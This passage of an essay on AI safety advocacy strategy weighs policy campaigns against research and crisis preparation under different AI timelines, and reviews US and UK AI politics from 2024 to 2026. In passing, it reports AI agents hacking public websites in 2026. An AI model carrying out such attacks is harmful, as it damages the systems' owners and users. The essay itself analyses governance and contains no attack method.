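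With very long timelines, the second factor is close to 1, so only *q*/*r* matters, and *q* depends heavily on access to officials. Short timelines favor the faster kind of work. Suppose the research has a 4 percent chance of success (*r*) and takes 15 years, while the campaign has a 2 percent chance (*q*) and takes 5. Policy is then the better choice for anyone whose median timeline is under 10 years. If officials lose interest and *q* falls to 1 percent, the cutoff drops to 5 years. An organization with a median of 8 years should then go back to research, and one with a median of 4 should stay in policy, although both face the same hostile government.

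The ratio is a poor guide when very little time remains. With a median of one year and *q* at 2 percent, the ratio favors policy by a factor of 512, but only because the research would almost certainly not finish in time. The campaign has a 3 percent chance of finishing in time. Someone in that position should probably drop both the research and the campaign and look for work that could matter within months.

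### A five-year campaign or a year of preparation

An organization might have to choose between two policy projects. One is a campaign for a licensing law, which would take five years to pass and come into force. The other is a year of emergency preparation, in which staff draft short bills, get to know the officials who would handle a crisis, and agree on who will call whom. They then wait for an event that makes AI the most urgent issue in politics.

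Suppose the campaign has a 10 percent chance of success while officials are receptive and a 4 percent chance when they are not. Suppose also that, once the preparation is finished, there is a 40 percent chance that a usable crisis comes before transformative AI, and a 15 percent chance that such a crisis leads to a good law. The finished preparation then has a 6 percent chance of leading to a good law. The table adjusts each figure for the chance that transformative AI arrives before the work is finished.

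| Median timeline | Five-year campaign, receptive officials | Five-year campaign, unreceptive officials | Emergency preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8.4% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 5 years | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 2 years | 1.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

If its median timeline is 20 years, the organization should campaign while officials are receptive and prepare for a crisis when they aren't. With a median of 2 years, it should prepare for a crisis even while officials are receptive. Campaigning and preparing are equally good while officials are receptive if the median is about five and a half years. The choice is less stark in practice, because a bill drafted for a crisis can also be useful in an ordinary session of Congress.

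### How the politics turned

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the state's AI risk-assessment bill. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The final communiqué of the Paris summit that February still covered safety, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The US AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports.

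Safety advocates had not expected the change to be so large. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, they went to Paris assuming that other participants would still respect the process begun at Bletchley, and many underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. Many people in the field still expected transformative AI within a few years, and the forecasts that lengthened in 2025 did so by only a year or two. Under these conditions, organizations motivated by short timelines should have behaved differently from those motivated by a political opening.

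Leicht had already written in December 2024 that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He doubted that the advocacy had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. Advocates had raised awareness, but he expected smaller AI harms to do that anyway. The advocates had also provoked an organized, well-funded opposition. SB 1047's critics now knew one another and would need less time to mobilize against the next bill.

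He gave two reasons why early laws were hard to defend. A law against future dangers imposes paperwork immediately but benefits nobody for years. Warnings also lose their caveats as they pass through short meetings and press reports. Some policymakers came away believing that AI-assisted bioweapons were a more urgent threat than the evidence later suggested, which damaged the advocates' credibility.

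Leicht argued that lobbying in a bad year can lower the chance of success in a good one, which the calculation leaves out. An organization might therefore be right to stop even if it has nothing better to do. He accepted that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, without smaller accidents first. Britain was also an exception to his account, since its new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's safety commitments.

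### What organizations did

The Center for AI Policy, the clearest case of an organization leaving policy work, closed involuntarily for lack of money. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed eight bipartisan bills that the center had endorsed but Congress had never passed. In the center's last normal week, a colleague finished estimating the cost of its own proposed comprehensive law. Green-Lowe, by then the executive director, had appealed for donations when about 30 days of funding remained. He warned that closing would damage relationships with Congress and make later advocates' work harder.

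The center's staff therefore wanted to continue policy work when officials were unreceptive, but its donors wouldn't pay for it. The donors may have thought the opportunity had passed. However, a former employee mainly blamed hasty hiring and funders' tendency to prefer research to advocacy, neither of which has much to do with how receptive Congress was.

Other advocates turned to the states. In California, Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, a narrower successor to the vetoed bill. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This fits the opportunity explanation, under which organizations should move to friendlier governments when their own loses interest.

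Some activists tried to build a mass movement. Transformer describes protests and hunger strikes, including Michael Trazzi's week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The hunger strikers appealed to AI companies and asked nothing of governments. Supporters of mass campaigning could point out that gains from quiet lobbying had proved fragile, since Trump had undone Biden's order and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the AI Act. The industry was also spending heavily. In August 2025, investors and an OpenAI co-founder backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), with more than $100 million.

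Leicht objected that a popular movement would end up with crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and would associate moderate organizations with people the public sees as cranks. A movement can also be too slow for someone who expects transformative AI by 2030. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, took hope from how quickly the British campaign against slavery changed public opinion. But the campaign's main committee, founded in 1787, had to wait 20 years for a law against the slave trade, and abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades.

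Elections offer a quicker way to change who holds power. By June 2026, supporters and opponents of AI were spending tens of millions of dollars on the midterms, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026). In October, Curi (2026) reported on the safety side's spending in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that safety groups had become a major source of election money, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the previous quarter.

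Donors to these groups were trying to replace unreceptive politicians instead of waiting for them to change their minds. The timeline explanation predicts this change of method. But the donors also had a political opening, since voters wanted AI regulation while the federal government resisted it.

### Arguments for staying

By early 2025, some people in AI governance thought that short timelines and the new administration had made many existing plans obsolete. People had made those plans expecting an ordinary government, probably a Democratic one, and several years to work in. They had also expected a comfortable American lead over China, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just built a reasoning model comparable to one of OpenAI's at much lower cost. And companies seemed likely to use their best models internally for some time before releasing them, so a law that applied only at release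 could miss the most dangerous ones.

On this argument, someone who thought AGI had even a 30 percent chance of arriving within four years might make that scenario their top priority, and should heavily discount any plan that needed longer. A national version of SB 1047 looked much less promising, as did hoping that Washington would copy European rules. Winning over conservatives, working with Trump's allies and building a mass movement looked better. So did taking a job at a leading AI company, the only one of these suggestions that would take people out of politics.

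Whittlestone recommends staying in policy work, and her argument doesn't rely on short timelines. She gives examples of safety policies that would also serve a government's other aims. AI-assisted vaccine research could appeal to a ministry that wants growth, and would also help against engineered pathogens. A government team that tracks what AI can do could spot commercial trends as well as dangers. Preparing for a cyberattack on the power grid makes sense whatever a minister thinks about the risk of extinction. She warns advocates against disguising a safety measure as something else.

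Whittlestone wants the field to pursue this approach while also arguing for more political interest and preparing for its return. She admits doing all three would be a long shot for any one organization, so her advice applies more to how the field should divide its work than to when a particular group should stop. A group that is good only at writing licensing laws might reasonably shrink while one that understands infrastructure security expands.

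*Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026, comes closest to asking whether too little time remains. It describes the plan that much of the field followed in 2024. AI companies would promise to pause if tests found certain dangers, which would give researchers time to use AI systems to help solve alignment. According to the series, by 2026 company commitments had weakened, AI progress looked fast enough to make nearly full automation of coding possible by 2028, and the American administration openly opposed AI safety.

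*Have we already lost?* still answered no, citing the American public's distrust of AI, the survival of most government safety institutes, and dangers that had become concrete enough for politicians to understand. European governments had also become more willing to defy the United States, so they might take drastic action if someone convinced them of the risk. Except for the survival of the institutes, these are mostly reasons to expect future political openings. The author also had shorter timelines, and someone who holds both beliefs has little reason to leave policy work.

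The head of CeSIA went further and argued that advocacy was where extra effort would do the most good. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which leaders in AI safety named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. That is striking after two poor years, though the respondents were attending a summit on existential security and may not represent the whole field. Anthropic's Fable 5 model had caught some policymakers' attention, but according to the essay they were worrying about the wrong risks. Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, had helped start conversations about cyberattacks in ministerial meetings, but these usually went no further, and some officials asked whether it was all hype.

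### Waiting for a shock

Staying through a bad period makes more sense if a crisis is likely to end it. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* recommends that every AI organization write a list of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and revise it twice a year. The title refers to the last weeks before Covid-19 took over American politics. In a crisis, officials have little time to think and rely on what they already know. In 2008, Ben Bernanke, the head of the Federal Reserve, could draw on years of studying the Great Depression. The American government also drew on its past when it chose to fight Iraq after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

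The essay recounts regular meetings with people in the San Francisco area who expected upheaval within two or three years. Asked what they would do when AI suddenly became the top issue, most said they would fly to Washington and talk to people they knew. Some readers of an earlier version later said this kind of planning had been very helpful in responding to a smaller incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

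*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London institute Chatham House, considers how a crisis could lead to international coordination. It recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments can use when the moment comes. For example, an American-led amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, was ready years in advance. Institutions matter too, and the paper attributes international cooperation after the Chernobyl disaster partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gave governments a place to negotiate.

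Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts that advocates can count on such a shock. Safeguards may stop most small misuses of AI, so that only a determined attacker gets through and causes a catastrophe. Near misses rarely make headlines, and job losses may be too gradual to cause alarm. Even after a disaster, investigators might discover AI's role only after the public has lost interest. A shock could also empower people other than AI safety advocates. If AI caused mass unemployment, politicians would turn to unions and employers, and might regard the advocates as part of the problem. Leicht suggests better methods for tracing AI's role in disasters, and alliances with groups the field has neglected.

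In the earlier example, some of these objections lower the 40 percent chance of a usable crisis, and others lower the 15 percent chance of turning it into a good law. If Leicht's doubts halved both numbers, emergency preparation would have at most a 1.5 percent chance of producing a good law. The five-year campaign would then be better for anyone with a median above about three years, even with unreceptive officials.

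### Congress in September 2026

A partial test came in 2026. In June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government evaluations of the most powerful models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In late summer, AI agents hacked public websites, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears about AI, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risk. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that senators negotiating a bipartisan safety bill were responding largely to the resignation.

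On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce their bill the following week. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that by 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. But the Speaker had signaled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, who wanted companies to build in a "kill switch", told them that passing a broader AI bill before the election would be impossible.

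The first of these reports came less than a week before the last. An organization that had left policy work in 2025 could not have returned in time, because hiring alone can take two or three months. The shock also helped proposals that already existed, including a House bill to require kill switches. So even an organization that cares only about political opportunity has reason to keep at least a small staff and some finished drafts through a bad period.

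But attention lasted beyond September. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the issue. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that three House members were launching a caucus on AI safety in December, and that Democrats would control both chambers from January. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a joint committee modeled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology after 1946. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, doubted that Congress would ever act against an industry that funds its members' campaigns.

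An organization that had scaled down its policy work for lack of access would now have good reason to return. For an organization with very short timelines, the new opening may come too late for ordinary laws. If Congress passed a law in late 2027 that took effect a year later, it would come after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who accepts their forecast should probably prefer emergency powers or an executive order to a new licensing agency.

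### Payrolls, skills and donors

Organizations may also have stayed in policy because leaving is hard. Their staff have training and contacts in government, and a lobbyist can't easily become an alignment researcher. Their donors gave money for policy work, sometimes for several years at a time. These obstacles apply whether a group entered policy because it saw a political opening or because it expected short timelines, so staying through 2025 doesn't show which motive it had.

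Some of this inertia is sensible. Suppose a policy team costs $1 million a year, and dismissing and later rebuilding it would cost $1.5 million. If the organization expects officials to regain interest within a year and a half, keeping the team is cheaper, even if the team achieves nothing in the meantime. The team would also be ready as soon as interest returned, which mattered in September 2026.

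The same reasons can also keep a team in policy work when it should leave. The people best placed to judge whether policy work is still worthwhile usually earn their living from it, so the self-interest that Kingdon described applies here. The head of CeSIA told readers to discount the case for advocacy because it came from someone who runs an advocacy organization. Green-Lowe was trying to save an advocacy group when he published the essay's estimate that American AI governance had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

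Inertia can't explain newcomers, who have no staff to protect. New policy and advocacy groups kept appearing in 2024, and most of the safety side's election money came even later. Inertia also doesn't explain why existing groups would change their methods, since a group that stays out of habit would probably keep holding the same meetings.

An organization could avoid staying in policy work out of inertia by deciding in advance what would make it leave. The field's plan in 2024 relied on a similar commitment from AI companies, which were to say which test results would make them pause. An advocacy group could promise to review its policy work if its median AI timeline grew beyond ten years, or if it went a year without meeting a legislator willing to introduce a bill.
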